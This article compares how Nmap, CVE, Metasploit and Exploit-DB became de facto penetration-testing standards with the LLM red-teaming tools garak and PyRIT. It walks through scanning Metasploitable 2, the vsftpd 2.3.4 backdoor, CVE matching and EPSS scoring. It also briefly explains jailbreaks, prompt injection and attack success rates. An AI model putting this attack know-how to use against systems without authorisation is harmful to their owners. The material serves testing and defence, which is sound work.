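# How penetration-testing tools became de facto standards, and whether garak and PyRIT are doing the same for language models

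## What makes a testing tool a de facto standard

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Testers have long used much the same free tools and reference lists: the network scanner Nmap, the CVE system of numbers for known software flaws, the exploit archive Exploit-DB and the attack toolkit Metasploit. They settled on these out of habit and convenience, before any standards body was involved. Two newer open-source programs, garak (maintained by the chip maker NVIDIA) and Microsoft's PyRIT, now serve a similar purpose for people who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

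### Terms and stages

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an adversary can exploit. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced garak, take this definition from cybersecurity and call the AI counterpart "nebulous". An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities have several public exploits, and many have none.

A scanner is a program that sends traffic to machines and interprets the replies. A port scanner such as Nmap finds which machines are on and which of their ports (numbered channels for network connections) accept traffic. A vulnerability scanner also compares what it finds with a list of known flaws. An exploit framework is a library of exploits in a common form, with the software to launch them. In Metasploit, according to the public-sector technology outlet GCN, the user picks a target, an exploit and a payload, which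 is the code that runs once the exploit succeeds.

The usual order of work appears in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2008. NIST counts four phases and splits one of them in two, which gives five steps:

1. Agree the scope. The tester and the client settle rules and goals, and management approves them in writing. Nobody touches the target yet.
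2. Discover. The tester looks for machines, open ports and running services, and notes software versions where the services reveal them. Employee names from public web pages count too, and so does paper from the bins.
3. Identify. The tester compares the services, applications and operating systems with vulnerability databases and with personal knowledge of flaws.
4. Exploit. The tester attacks the suspected flaws. An exploit often yields only partial access, or just more knowledge of the network, and the tester then goes back to discovery from the new position.
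5. Report. The tester describes the flaws, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

NIST offers this as one acceptable division among many, and has reporting run alongside the other phases, since testers keep logs throughout.

A successful exploit confirms that a flaw exists, while a vulnerability scanner checks only whether one may be present. NIST warns that scanners have high false positive rates. Most penetration tests also look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw, which a list of scan results does not show.

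The guide fixes the order of the steps but leaves their contents largely open. In step three, the flaws a tester looks for depend on what the databases contain and what the tester knows. NIST observes that manual testing can find new or obscure flaws that automated scanners miss, but is much slower. It also suggests that one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk of damage, with regular scanning in between. On that schedule, organizations spend most of the year checking only for the flaws on a scanner's built-in list.

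The tools arrived over almost three decades. Nmap came out on 1 September 1997, and the CVE List opened to the public in September 1999. Metasploit followed in late 2003. The Exploit Database (Exploit-DB) went online in November 2009. garak dates from 2023 and PyRIT from February 2024.

### Formal and de facto standards

A formal standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by a set procedure, and laws and contracts can make it binding. A de facto standard is a tool, format or list that practitioners treat as the norm although no standards body requires it. It often solves a coordination problem, where everybody gains from using the same thing and the particular choice matters less.

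CVE began because, in the late 1990s, each maker of security tools named and counted flaws in its own way. Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government, could not tell whether two tools were testing for the same vulnerability. According to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), one tool that claimed to check for 400 vulnerabilities covered about as many distinct problems as another that claimed 200. Buyers therefore could not judge the tools' coverage by comparing these counts.

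Christey and his colleague David Mann proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999, and the list opened that September with 321 entries. By December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with it, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Official recognition came later, when NIST recommended CVE to US agencies in 2002 and the International Telecommunication Union, a treaty-based standards body, adopted it as Recommendation X.1520 in 2011. Although CVE now has formal standing, the security news site PortSwigger still described it as the world's de facto standard in *CVE board looks ahead to the next 20 years of vulnerability identification*.

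Nmap became a standard faster, and without a committee. Packt's *Nmap's humble beginnings*, an extract from a book on the tool, describes it as the de facto port scanner of hackers and security professionals by March 1998, six months after its release. That judgement was made in hindsight, but an event from the same month supports it. Renaud Deraison asked for permission to reuse Nmap's code in his own scanner, which became Nessus.

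Written methods and popular tools can coexist, and people who test language models can use either or both. The security foundation OWASP published a written method for generative AI, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, on 20 October 2026. It has eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation, and its outline resembles that of the NIST guide.

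### Five signs

Download counts are a poor guide to whether a tool has become a de facto standard, because people download tools they never rely on. Outsiders can see five other signs.

- Other people use its identifiers. Makers of operating systems put CVE numbers in their own security advisories.
- Testers take its default scope, meaning what it tests when the user changes no settings, as the scope. Naabu, a port scanner from another developer, checks Nmap's "Top 100" ports unless told otherwise, according to ProjectDiscovery's *Running Naabu*.
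- Other tools read its output. The US National Vulnerability Database builds on the CVE List and stays synchronised with it.
- Courses and exams teach it. OffSec, the training company that runs Exploit-DB, has a rule for Metasploit in its OSCP+ penetration-testing exam: candidates may use it on one target machine only.
- Buyers or auditors ask for it. In June 2004 the US Defense Information Systems Agency issued an order that required certain security products to use CVE identifiers.

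These signs carry different weight. Shared identifiers and readable output make results from different people comparable without limiting where a tester looks for flaws, whereas a default scope affects the search itself. By default, Nmap scans the 1,000 most common ports for each protocol, according to the *Port Specification and Scan Order* page of its manual. That is about 1.5 per cent of the 65,535 available. The choice is based on measurements of which ports are in common use, and it is sensible for most purposes. But a service on an unusual port will be missing from the report unless somebody changes the setting.

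OffSec bans mass vulnerability scanners and automatic exploitation tools from its exam. It also limits the use of Metasploit, apparently for a similar reason, so that candidates show they can work without it. The limit is good evidence that candidates know Metasploit, but it is hardly an endorsement of the tool.

Three of the five examples come from CVE, which is a list of names rather than a program. A CVE number is very easy to copy into an advisory or a purchase order, whereas a program has to be installed, learned and kept up to date. Metasploit partly became a standard in a different way, through outsiders doing their work in its format. GCN reported that by 2012, people who disclosed a new software flaw often published a Metasploit module with it.

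### How testing a language model differs

Testers of language models try to make a model, or an application built on it, fail. They call this work red teaming. One common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's.

When Microsoft released PyRIT, it explained that repeating an attack on traditional software would likely give similar results, while a generative AI system can answer the same input differently each time. The model, the surrounding application and the plugins it calls can all cause this variation. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes running each attack many times and treating its success rate as a property of the attack. If a jailbreak works one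 time in five, a single try will miss it 80 per cent of the time. garak collects five answers for each prompt by default, and five independent tries would still miss the jailbreak about 33 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power).

What counts as a failure also depends on the operator's policy. A model that writes malware on request has failed if it works on a bank's help desk, but it may be working as intended at a company that tests antivirus software. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." The same is true of ordinary software to a lesser degree, since an open port may be a mistake on one network and intended on another. But a flaw that gives a stranger administrator rights violates almost any owner's policy, and language-model testing has few cases so clear.

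A person or program must then apply the policy to thousands of answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion from the judge, though test reports often conflate them. The criterion, *s*(*R*; *P*), equals 1 if response *R* to harmful prompt *P* really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. The judge, *J*(*R*; *P*), is the person or program that stands in for the criterion during the test. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so it is calculated from *J*, but the reader of the report wants to know about *s*. The gap between the judge and the criterion is much smaller for a port scanner. With garak and PyRIT, the built-in evaluator affects the result as much as the built-in attacks do.

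### What garak borrows from Nmap and Metasploit

The designers of garak had the older tools in mind. Derczynski and colleagues write that it "mimics the mechanics of Nmap", because it sends prompts and analyses the answers much as Nmap sends packets and analyses the responses. Contributors add new attacks as probes, small units of code that each target one kind of failure. Derczynski and colleagues call this "analogous to the Metasploit Framework", where contributors add exploits for new vulnerabilities. The current project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, repeats the comparison for newcomers who know either tool.

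This is a fair description of how the tools work, but it fits their results less well. A successful Metasploit exploit can give the tester access to a machine, which the tester can demonstrate to the client. A hit in garak is text that a program has flagged, and the client may reasonably reply that the text breaks none of their rules.

The garak paper calls it "pointless" to treat the tool's results as a benchmark, because users can configure every run differently and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. The tool is meant to support exploration by people. Yet by default garak tries every active probe in a collection of more than 190, with the detectors that each probe recommends. A hurried user who accepts those settings adopts garak's list of weaknesses to test for and its definition of failure.

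PyRIT leaves more to the person running it. Microsoft says that a security professional supplies the first set of harmful prompts and stays in control of the strategy, and that the tool does not replace manual red teaming. The first release included well-known public jailbreaks to get users started, though, and people tend to use starter examples as the test itself.

General statements about popularity don't show how far either tool has become a norm. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues found no single widely used tool for auditing language models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) listed PyRIT and garak among the most widely adopted tools, together with Promptfoo and Meta's Purple Llama CyberSecEval. The field is crowded, and a tool can be widely adopted without showing any of the five signs.

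NVIDIA gives its own tool, garak, an official role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as using it for "a highest-priority assessment of models before release". The reviewers still scored NVIDIA at 0 per cent for open-ended red teaming by third parties. To meet that criterion, qualified experts must look for kinds of risk that nobody had considered, and a scanner that collects known weaknesses does not do this. A developer's use of its own tool is weak evidence of a wider norm, but the score shows that the search for new kinds of risk can be missing when a developer relies on a scanner.

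The questions for garak and PyRIT are which of the five signs they show today and how much their built-in prompts and evaluators determine which weaknesses testers look for and report. The older tools have a much longer record on both questions.

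## Finding hosts and services with Nmap

Testers typically use Nmap for discovery, the second step in NIST's order of work. Metasploitable 2, a version of Ubuntu Linux made deliberately vulnerable for practice, is a convenient example to scan. Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* warns owners never to expose it to a hostile network. The machine runs many services, including vsftpd 2.3.4, a server that transfers files using an old protocol called FTP.

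### What a scan does

A full scan has four stages: host discovery, port probing, version detection and scripts. A plain `nmap` command followed by an address runs only the first two, and the tester has to request the others.

Nmap starts with host discovery, which checks which addresses belong to running machines. It sends each address a few small packets, such as the echo request that the ping command uses, and treats any reply, even a refusal from a closed port, as proof that the machine is on. By default Nmap skips addresses that don't reply, so a machine whose firewall drops these packets will be missing from the results unless the tester turns the check off.

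**Port probing.** Most services use TCP, a protocol in which two machines set up a connection before exchanging data. Nmap sends each port a SYN packet, which is a request to connect. A SYN-ACK reply means that a program is accepting connections there, and a reset means that none is. Silence usually means that a firewall dropped the packet. Nmap's *Chapter 4. Port Scanning Overview* sorts the outcomes into six states:

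- `open`: a program accepts connections or packets on the port.
- `closed`: the machine replies, but no program is listening.
- `filtered`: something blocks the probes, so Nmap cannot tell whether the port is open.
- `unfiltered`: the port is reachable, but Nmap cannot tell whether it is open. Only a scan type for mapping firewall rules gives this result.
- `open|filtered`: no reply came, and with this type of scan an open port may be silent too.
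- `closed|filtered`: Nmap cannot tell which of the two applies. Only one rare type of scan, the idle scan, gives this result.

The state Nmap reports for a port depends on where the scan comes from. Port 135 on a Windows machine may appear open to a scan from the same network but filtered to one from across the internet.

**Version detection.** An open port 21 suggests FTP, because that is the port's registered use, but any program can listen there. With the option `-sV`, Nmap connects and listens for about five seconds, according to Nmap's *Technique Described*. Many servers introduce themselves in that time with a line of text called a banner. The FTP server on Metasploitable 2 sends `220 (vsFTPd 2.3.4)`. Nmap compares the banner with about 3,000 patterns, and this one from Nmap's signature file matches:

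```
^220 \(vsFTPd ([-.\w]+)\)\r\n$
```

The inner brackets capture whatever text appears where the version number should be, and Nmap copies it into the version field. The product name and operating system are fixed text written into the signature.

Nmap stops probing a port once a reply fully matches a signature. If the reply shows only the kind of service, Nmap sends just the probes that suit that service. If the banner matches nothing, Nmap tries the probes listed for that port number and then the rest, except for those that rarely get a useful answer. When a service replies but fits no signature, Nmap prints the reply with a request that users who know the program submit it. A program that nobody has submitted is likely to stay unidentified. Submissions have expanded the signature file to 12,089 signatures for 1,246 protocols, according to Nmap's changelog for version 7.95 (April 2024).

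The Nmap Scripting Engine runs small add-on programs, called scripts, that can handle checks requiring more than one exchange. Nmap's *Version Detection Using NSE* gives the example of Skype version 2, which answered web requests like a web server but sent random-looking data in reply to anything else, so a tester had to send two probes and compare the answers. Nmap had 612 scripts by May 2025.

One of them concerns vsftpd 2.3.4, the FTP server on Metasploitable 2. In July 2011 somebody reported a backdoor (a hidden way in) in this version. Nmap's *Script ftp-vsftpd-backdoor* describes a test that tries to use the backdoor to run `id`, a harmless command that prints the current user's name. The script is not in the "default" category, so the popular option `-A`, which turns on version detection and the default scripts, does not run it. The script also depends on the previous stage, version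 detection. The source code in Debian's *ftp-vsftpd-backdoor.nse* skips the test if that stage has reported a different product or version, so a wrong signature can cancel the test without any notice in the output.

### The record for one service

Nmap can save its results as XML, a text format that other programs can read easily. Published scans of Metasploitable 2, such as HackerTarget's *Nmap Scan Report* (2012), and the signature above give this record for port 21:

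```
<port protocol="tcp" portid="21">
 <state state="open" reason="syn-ack" reason_ttl="64"/>
 <service name="ftp" product="vsftpd" version="2.3.4" ostype="Unix"
          method="probed" conf="10">
  <cpe>cpe:/a:vsftpd:vsftpd:2.3.4</cpe>
 </service>
 <script id="ftp-anon" output="Anonymous FTP login allowed (FTP code 230)"/>
</port>
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `protocol`, `portid` | The port that Nmap probed |
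| `state` | One of the six states |
| `reason` | The reply behind the state, here a SYN-ACK |
| `reason_ttl` | A counter on the reply packet. Linux starts it at 64 and each router subtracts one, so no router lay in between |
| `name` | The kind of service |
| `product`, `version` | What the signature made of the banner |
| `ostype` | The operating system according to the signature, not a separate test |
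| `method` | `probed` if the name comes from a reply, `table` if Nmap only looked up the port number |
| `conf` | Confidence in the service name, from 1 to 10. A looked-up name gets 3 |
| `cpe` | A product name in a standard form, for matching with lists of known flaws |
| `script` | A script's name and findings. Here, anyone can log in without an account |

Nmap's *XML Output (-oX)* notes that `method` and `conf` appear in no other output format. The usual on-screen table puts a question mark after a service name guessed from the port number, but only when version detection is on. Without it, the names are normally all guesses, and none are marked. The top of the XML file also holds the exact command (`args`) and the range of ports scanned (`scaninfo`). These two fields show whether the tester changed the default scope, so they are worth asking for when judging a report.

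Metasploit imports this file with its `db_import` command (Phillips, 2021, *Converting NMAP XML Files to HTML with xsltproc*). A tester can also run the scan from inside Metasploit with `db_nmap`, which saves the output to the database. The `hosts` and `services` commands then list the results. In University of the Pacific's *Lab 5*, students look up the FTP server's version in the "info" column of the services list.

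Phillips turns the XML into a readable web report with xsltproc, a free converter. Other programs also read the file. Elastic's *nmap* add-on turns each port on each host into a separate event for search and monitoring, and a script by the GitHub user milo2012 reads the file alongside a list of Metasploit modules. Their use of the format is good evidence that it is a de facto standard.

### The default 1,000 ports

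The measurements behind Nmap's default ports date from 2008. Nmap's author, known as Fyodor, spent that summer scanning tens of millions of internet hosts, and added data that companies had collected inside their own networks. According to *Nmap ports rating* (Miller, 2018), a port's frequency is the share of scanned machines on which it was open. Before calculating frequencies, the developers removed obvious anomalies, such as machines with no open ports or an enormous number of them. Port 80, used for web pages, had the highest frequency of any TCP port, at 0.48.

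Nmap's *Port Selection Data and Strategies* reports what share of all open ports a scan of the most frequent ones catches. For a network with 200 open TCP ports, the shares work out as follows:

| TCP ports scanned | Share caught | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the fast option, `-F`) | 78% | 156 | 44 |
| 1,000 (the default) | 93% | 186 | 14 |
| 1,558 | 95% | 190 | 10 |
| 3,328 | 99% | 198 | 2 |
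| all | 100% | 200 | 0 |

The shares are averages over the networks that Fyodor measured, and a scan of a particular network can find a much smaller share. A full scan of Metasploitable 2 by the website HackingLoops found 30 open TCP ports. A default scan found 23, according to the log in *nmap을 통한 버전 스캔*, a Korean post about what is evidently the same machine. That is 77 per cent, compared with the average of 93. One of the ports missing from the default list is 3632, where HackerTarget found distcc, a program that distributes compiling work across machines.

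Fyodor expected such differences. In his 2006 message *Nmap's default ports*, he noted that the top ports depend on which targets one selects and how their firewalls filter traffic. Administrators also move services to unusual ports, and some companies run software that few others use. In *How to estimate Coverage and number of scanning ports*, nnposter (2019) needed 4,313 ports to cover 95 per cent of the open ones at one large company, compared with 1,558 in Fyodor's data. Those 4,313 were the ports most often open at that company. A default scan there would miss more than 5 per cent of the open ports, and probably far more, because Nmap's list ranks ports by their frequency elsewhere.

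The public internet differs even more from the 2008 figures. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (2023) estimates that scanning the 5,000 most populated ports misses 63 per cent of internet services, which is hard to reconcile with Nmap's 99 per cent for 3,328 ports. The years between the measurements and the machines that Nmap's developers removed from their data may explain part of the gap. The company network suggests that internal networks are closer to Nmap's figures. But Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2023) found in *LZR* that services on unusual ports are more likely to be insecure, so they matter more than their number suggests.

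Nmap's port data is also old. In 2018 the project asked users for new scans because the data was "no longer up-to-date", according to its appeal, quoted in *Can you send the Nmap Project some scan data?* (Heinrich, 2020). Jokinen (2022), in *Most popular ports updated last*, found that the frequencies for web ports had not changed since September 2008. The changelog entries from version 7.95 to 7.99 (March 2026) list no new frequencies. Redis, a widely used database first released in 2009, listens on port 6379, which is not among the 1,000 ports Nmap scans by default.

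### How scans go wrong

Nmap reports ports as `filtered` when a firewall drops its packets. It often summarizes them in a single line, such as "Not shown: 95 filtered ports" in an example from Nmap's *Chapter 7. Service and Application Version Detection*. This line means that the scan could not determine from its position whether those ports were open. A scan from inside the firewall may find some of them open, so the line does not show that they are closed.

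UDP, the other main protocol, is harder to scan because it has no opening exchange. Many UDP services ignore packets they don't understand, and Nmap then reports the port as `open|filtered`. Version detection helps because Nmap changes the state to `open` if any of its probes gets a reply. In University of the Pacific's *Lab 3*, students combine a UDP scan with version detection on Metasploitable 2 and confirm that four UDP ports are open.

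More often, the tester doesn't scan UDP at all. The plain command covers only TCP, so its output looks the same whether or not the network has UDP services. A UDP scan at the default setting finds only about 49 per cent of open UDP ports. If the 200 open ports in the example were UDP, it would miss about 102 of them.

Wrong version strings are the hardest errors to spot, because they look like good results. In *service-probe question*, Sellers (2009) scanned a server running IBM's AIX system, and Nmap reported it as HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's rival system. Two signatures matched the same banner. The signature file now has an entry that reads "HP-UX or AIX ftpd", which is less precise but accurate.

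A server can also send a false banner on purpose. Debian's *dionaea_scan.xml* appears to be a scan of dionaea, a honeypot (a decoy that imitates real services to attract attackers). The record lists its web server as nginx with a `conf` of 10, the top score, which means only that a reply matched a signature.

### The case for a common default

The main argument for the default is speed. Scan time is roughly proportional to the number of ports, so a full TCP scan takes about 65 times as long as a default one. How much this matters depends on the network. In the Korean log, Nmap probed 1,000 ports in 0.06 seconds and then spent 11 seconds identifying the 23 services. At that rate, probing all 65,535 ports would take about four seconds. Testers of a small, unfiltered network therefore have little reason to accept the default, and Phillips routinely scans every TCP port on the practice machine.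 Across thousands of machines behind firewalls, where Nmap must wait for missing replies and retry, a full scan may take longer than the client has paid for.

The default also makes scans comparable. Two testers who use it check the same ports, and a client can compare this year's scan with last year's. It even helps that the port list is old, because a change in the results then reflects a change in the network rather than in the list.

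However, testers who use the same settings all miss the same things. A second tester won't find the service on port 6379, and neither will whoever runs next year's test. An unusual port gives some protection from unskilled attackers, who often scan only the usual port of a program they can exploit. That protection is weak because, according to *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports*, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) already target vulnerable services on non-standard ports.

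## Matching findings to CVE and Exploit-DB records

Nmap's record for port 21 on Metasploitable 2 gives the product and version as vsftpd 2.3.4. The tester then looks up whether that version has a known flaw and whether anyone has published an exploit for it. The usual sources are the CVE List, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and Exploit-DB.

### How a flaw gets its number

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers, which consist of a year and a serial number. Many of these authorities are software makers that cover their own products. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the responsible authority, which reserves a number and publishes a record once the flaw is public.

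The vsftpd backdoor is CVE-2011-2523. According to the copy of its record in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2019), the Linux distributor Red Hat reserved the number on 15 June 2011. Someone planted the backdoor about two weeks later, so the number evidently came from a stock that Red Hat had reserved in advance. The record appeared on 27 November 2019, more than eight years after the backdoor.

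Red Hat's record is short. NVD later added a severity score, standard product names and a weakness type, which together are known as enrichment.

| Field | Red Hat's record | NVD's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Copies downloaded from 30 June to 3 July 2011 contain a backdoor that opens a command shell on port 6200 | A Spanish translation |
| Product | vsftpd 2.3.4, with the download dates | `cpe:2.3:a:vsftpd_project:vsftpd:2.3.4`, and Debian Linux 8, 9 and 10 |
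| Severity | None | 9.8 out of 10, "critical" |
| Weakness type | `UNKNOWN_TYPE` | CWE-78, the code for operating-system command injection |
| References | Six links | Labels on the links, such as "Exploit" |

The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a login is necessary. Here the answers give 3.9 for ease of exploitation and 5.9 for impact, which add up to a score of 9.8. The questions don't cover whether attackers use the flaw.

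Toolmakers released an exploit and a check for the vsftpd backdoor before its CVE record was published. The backdoor disappeared from the download on 3 July 2011, and Packet Storm's *VSFTPD 2.3.4 Backdoor Command Execution* (2011) reproduces a Metasploit module dated the next day. Nessus had a check by 6 July. With no CVE record to cite, people used numbers from other vulnerability databases. ZATAZ's *vsftpd v2.3.4 Backdoor Command Execution* refers to the flaw as OSVDB-73573, and Tenable's *vsftpd Smiley Face Backdoor* (2011), which describes the Nessus check, lists it as BID 48539. A tester who searches only for the CVE number can miss such pages.

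Delays like this still happen. The CVE Program calls a number "Reserved but Public" when advisories already use it but no record exists. The security company Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 such numbers on 5 October 2026. A tool that reads only the CVE List cannot find these flaws.

### From a version to a CVE number

A scanner uses the CPE, the standard product name in Nmap's record, to match a detected version to a CVE. A CPE's main fields are the type (`a` for application), maker, product and version. The scanner searches for NVD records that list the same product and cover the detected version.

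Matching can fail even when both names are sensible. Nmap's name for the FTP server is `cpe:/a:vsftpd:vsftpd:2.3.4`, but NVD lists the vendor as `vsftpd_project` and uses a newer format. A program that looked for an exact match would report no known flaw. The scanner needs a table of equivalent names, or it has to ignore the vendor. If it ignores the vendor, it may confuse two products that share a name.

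NVD's entry also omits the download dates. Red Hat's record limits the flaw to copies downloaded over a few days, but a CPE has no field for a download date, so NVD lists version 2.3.4 as a whole. A clean copy therefore gets the same critical finding as a backdoored one. NVD also lists three Debian releases as affected, although Debian's *CVE-2011-2523* notes that the backdoored version was never in the Debian archive. A scanner that matched on the operating system alone would flag every machine running those releases. Red Hat's *CVE-2011-2523* likewise states that the flaw did not affect the versions shipped with its Enterprise Linux 3 to 6.

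A more common false positive comes from security fixes that don't change a program's version number. Distributors that support a Linux release for years usually avoid upgrading its programs, because new versions can break things. Instead, they copy the security fix into the old version, which is known as backporting, and record the change only in the package number.

Freexian, a company that supports old Debian releases, lists a vsftpd package numbered `3.0.2-17+deb8u1` in *CVE-2011-2523*. The original developers' version is 3.0.2, the 17 is Debian's revision number, and the suffix marks the first update for Debian 8. The server's banner shows only 3.0.2. If NVD lists 3.0.2 as vulnerable to a flaw that Debian has fixed in this package, a scanner that relies on the banner will still report the flaw.

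A tester who can log in to the host can determine whether the flaw is present by comparing the full package version with the distributor's list of fixed versions. Without a login, the tester can try to exploit the flaw, as Nmap's backdoor script does for vsftpd. Either result is much better evidence than a banner match, so a report should identify which CVE findings are based only on a banner.

### Exploit-DB

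Exploit-DB began as milw0rm, an archive that a hacker known as str0ke started in early 2004 after another source of exploits, FrSIRT, became a private, paid service. According to the history published by the Exploit Database, people came to trust milw0rm because every exploit was checked before it was added. The work grew with the site, and in July 2009 str0ke announced that it would close. He relented the next day when users protested, and kept it going until OffSec took over in November. OffSec's *Offensive Security Exploit Archive Online* (2009) explains that the company recreated the milw0rm collection and opened it to new submissions. Where possible, OffSec also offers the vulnerable software, so testers can try an exploit before they use it on a client.

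According to the Exploit Database, its entries come from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. The site marks which entries have been verified, and unverified ones may not work.

Exploit-DB numbers its entries separately because each entry is a piece of code, while a CVE number identifies a flaw. One flaw can have several entries, and an entry may have no CVE number. OffSec told the CVE Program that it adds the relevant CVE number to an exploit when a CVE is updated. Users can then search the archive by CVE number.

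For the backdoor, such a search leads to entry 49757, by HerculesRD (2021), *vsftpd 2.3.4*. Its header has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | vsftpd 2.3.4 - Backdoor Command Execution |
| Date | 9 April 2021 |
| Version | vsftpd 2.3.4 |
| Tested on | debian |
| CVE | CVE-2011-2523 |

The "tested on" field is less informative than it looks because it doesn't specify a Debian release. Debian never shipped the backdoored version, so the author must have installed it from somewhere else.

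Exploit-DB entry 49757 links to the CVE record, which has no link back to Exploit-DB. The CVE record's six references lead to Debian, Red Hat, a mailing list, a French advisory service and two pages at Packet Storm, another exploit archive. A tester who reads only the CVE record would therefore find exploit code through Packet Storm, but not the Exploit-DB entry.

### Whether a public exploit predicts attacks

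Clients often want to start by fixing the flaws that have public exploits. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) checked how well this works by comparing 49,599 flaws in NVD, 8,122 with code in Exploit-DB, 114 in exploit kits sold on criminal markets, and 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Exploit-DB had code for only 393 of the 1,277 attacked flaws, or 31 per cent.

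| Where the flaw appears | Share that Symantec saw attacked |
|---|---|
| Criminal exploit kits | 75.7% |
| Exploit-DB, but no exploit kit | 4.1% |
| NVD only | 2.1% |

These raw shares could mislead because Exploit-DB may, for example, hold many exploits for obscure software that Symantec doesn't monitor. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control design that medical researchers used to link smoking with lung cancer, which compares patients with similar people without the disease. They treated the attacked flaws as the patients and repeatedly drew random samples from each of the other lists, matching flaws to the attacked ones by the kind of damage they allow. They then checked whether flaws with a CVSS score of 6 or more were attacked more often than flaws with lower scores.

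In the Exploit-DB samples, Symantec had seen attacks on 11.8 per cent of flaws with a score of at least 6 and 1.3 per cent of lower-scoring ones. In the NVD samples, the figures were 5.0 and 1.4 per cent. Among the higher-scoring flaws, those with public exploits were therefore more than twice as likely to have been attacked, although Symantec had seen no attacks on 88 per cent of those with public exploits.

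The journal version of the study, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014), concluded that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The existence of a public exploit was a significantly better guide, and the existence of an exploit on the criminal market was the best.

Symantec's data mostly cover mass attacks on ordinary users and may miss an attack aimed at one company. Penetration testers imitate attackers who target a single company, so the study is more useful for deciding which flaws a client should fix first than which ones a tester may skip. It also found that about 71 per cent of the flaws in Exploit-DB were rated easy to exploit, compared with 57 per cent of those that Symantec saw attacked. People seem to favour easy flaws when they publish exploits, so testers who rely on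 the archive will mostly try those.

Most flaws never get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 CVEs over six years and reports exploits for 3,164 of them in two common repositories. About 4.1 per cent of the CVEs had an exploit within a year. Half of the exploits appeared within two days, but a few came very late and raised the mean delay to 91 days.

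Other counts are much higher. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v3*, an older report reposted in 2026, found exploit code for 23 per cent of CVEs and attacks on 2 per cent. In Allodi and Massacci's data, Exploit-DB alone covered about 16 per cent of NVD. The studies cover different periods and count different sources, which probably explains most of the gap. A tester who writes that no public exploit exists should therefore name the archives they searched.

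### EPSS and the list of known exploited flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) combines many such signals into a probability. The version that Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues presented in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within twelve months of its disclosure. It used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Its successor, released in March 2022, was a machine-learning model with more than 1,000 variables.

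EPSS scores now estimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, and they are updated daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists among the inputs the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, online mentions and public exploit code. The version described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gets that code from sources that include Exploit-DB and Metasploit. Both therefore affect how companies that use EPSS rank flaws, even when nobody on staff has used either.

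EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement partly due to better detection of published exploit code. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out that the organisation behind EPSS does not share its data or code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

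The case for such a model is that severity scores flag far too many vulnerabilities. By Empirical Security's count, a rule to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more covers over half of all published vulnerabilities. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of exploitation for only around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, roughly 4 per cent of all CVEs.

An EPSS score forecasts attempts to exploit a vulnerability anywhere in the world, but a client needs to know whether the vulnerability is on its own network. OpenCVE's *CVE-2011-2523* (2019) gives the vsftpd backdoor a score of 96.2 per cent, even though the backdoored download was available for only a few days in 2011 and few working servers can still be running it. The score may well be right, because exploits for the backdoor are easy to find and somebody will probably try one this month. It may also be high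 partly because the model uses those exploits as inputs.

OpenCVE also shows that the backdoor is missing from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to this list after confirming that attackers are using it, and gives US federal agencies a deadline to deal with it. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that CISA added four flaws on 20 November 2026 with a deadline three days later. One of them, in SAP's NetWeaver software, had a CVSS score of 6.5, so a company that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left it unfixed.

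CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is no longer the only one. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup* carries similar catalogs from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL and the Shadowserver Foundation, among others, so anyone who reports a flaw as "known exploited" should name the list it is on.

### What changed in April 2026

Until 2026, NVD aimed to enrich every CVE. On 15 April it gave up that aim. NIST (2026) now gives priority to three groups:

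- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as defined under a 2021 executive order

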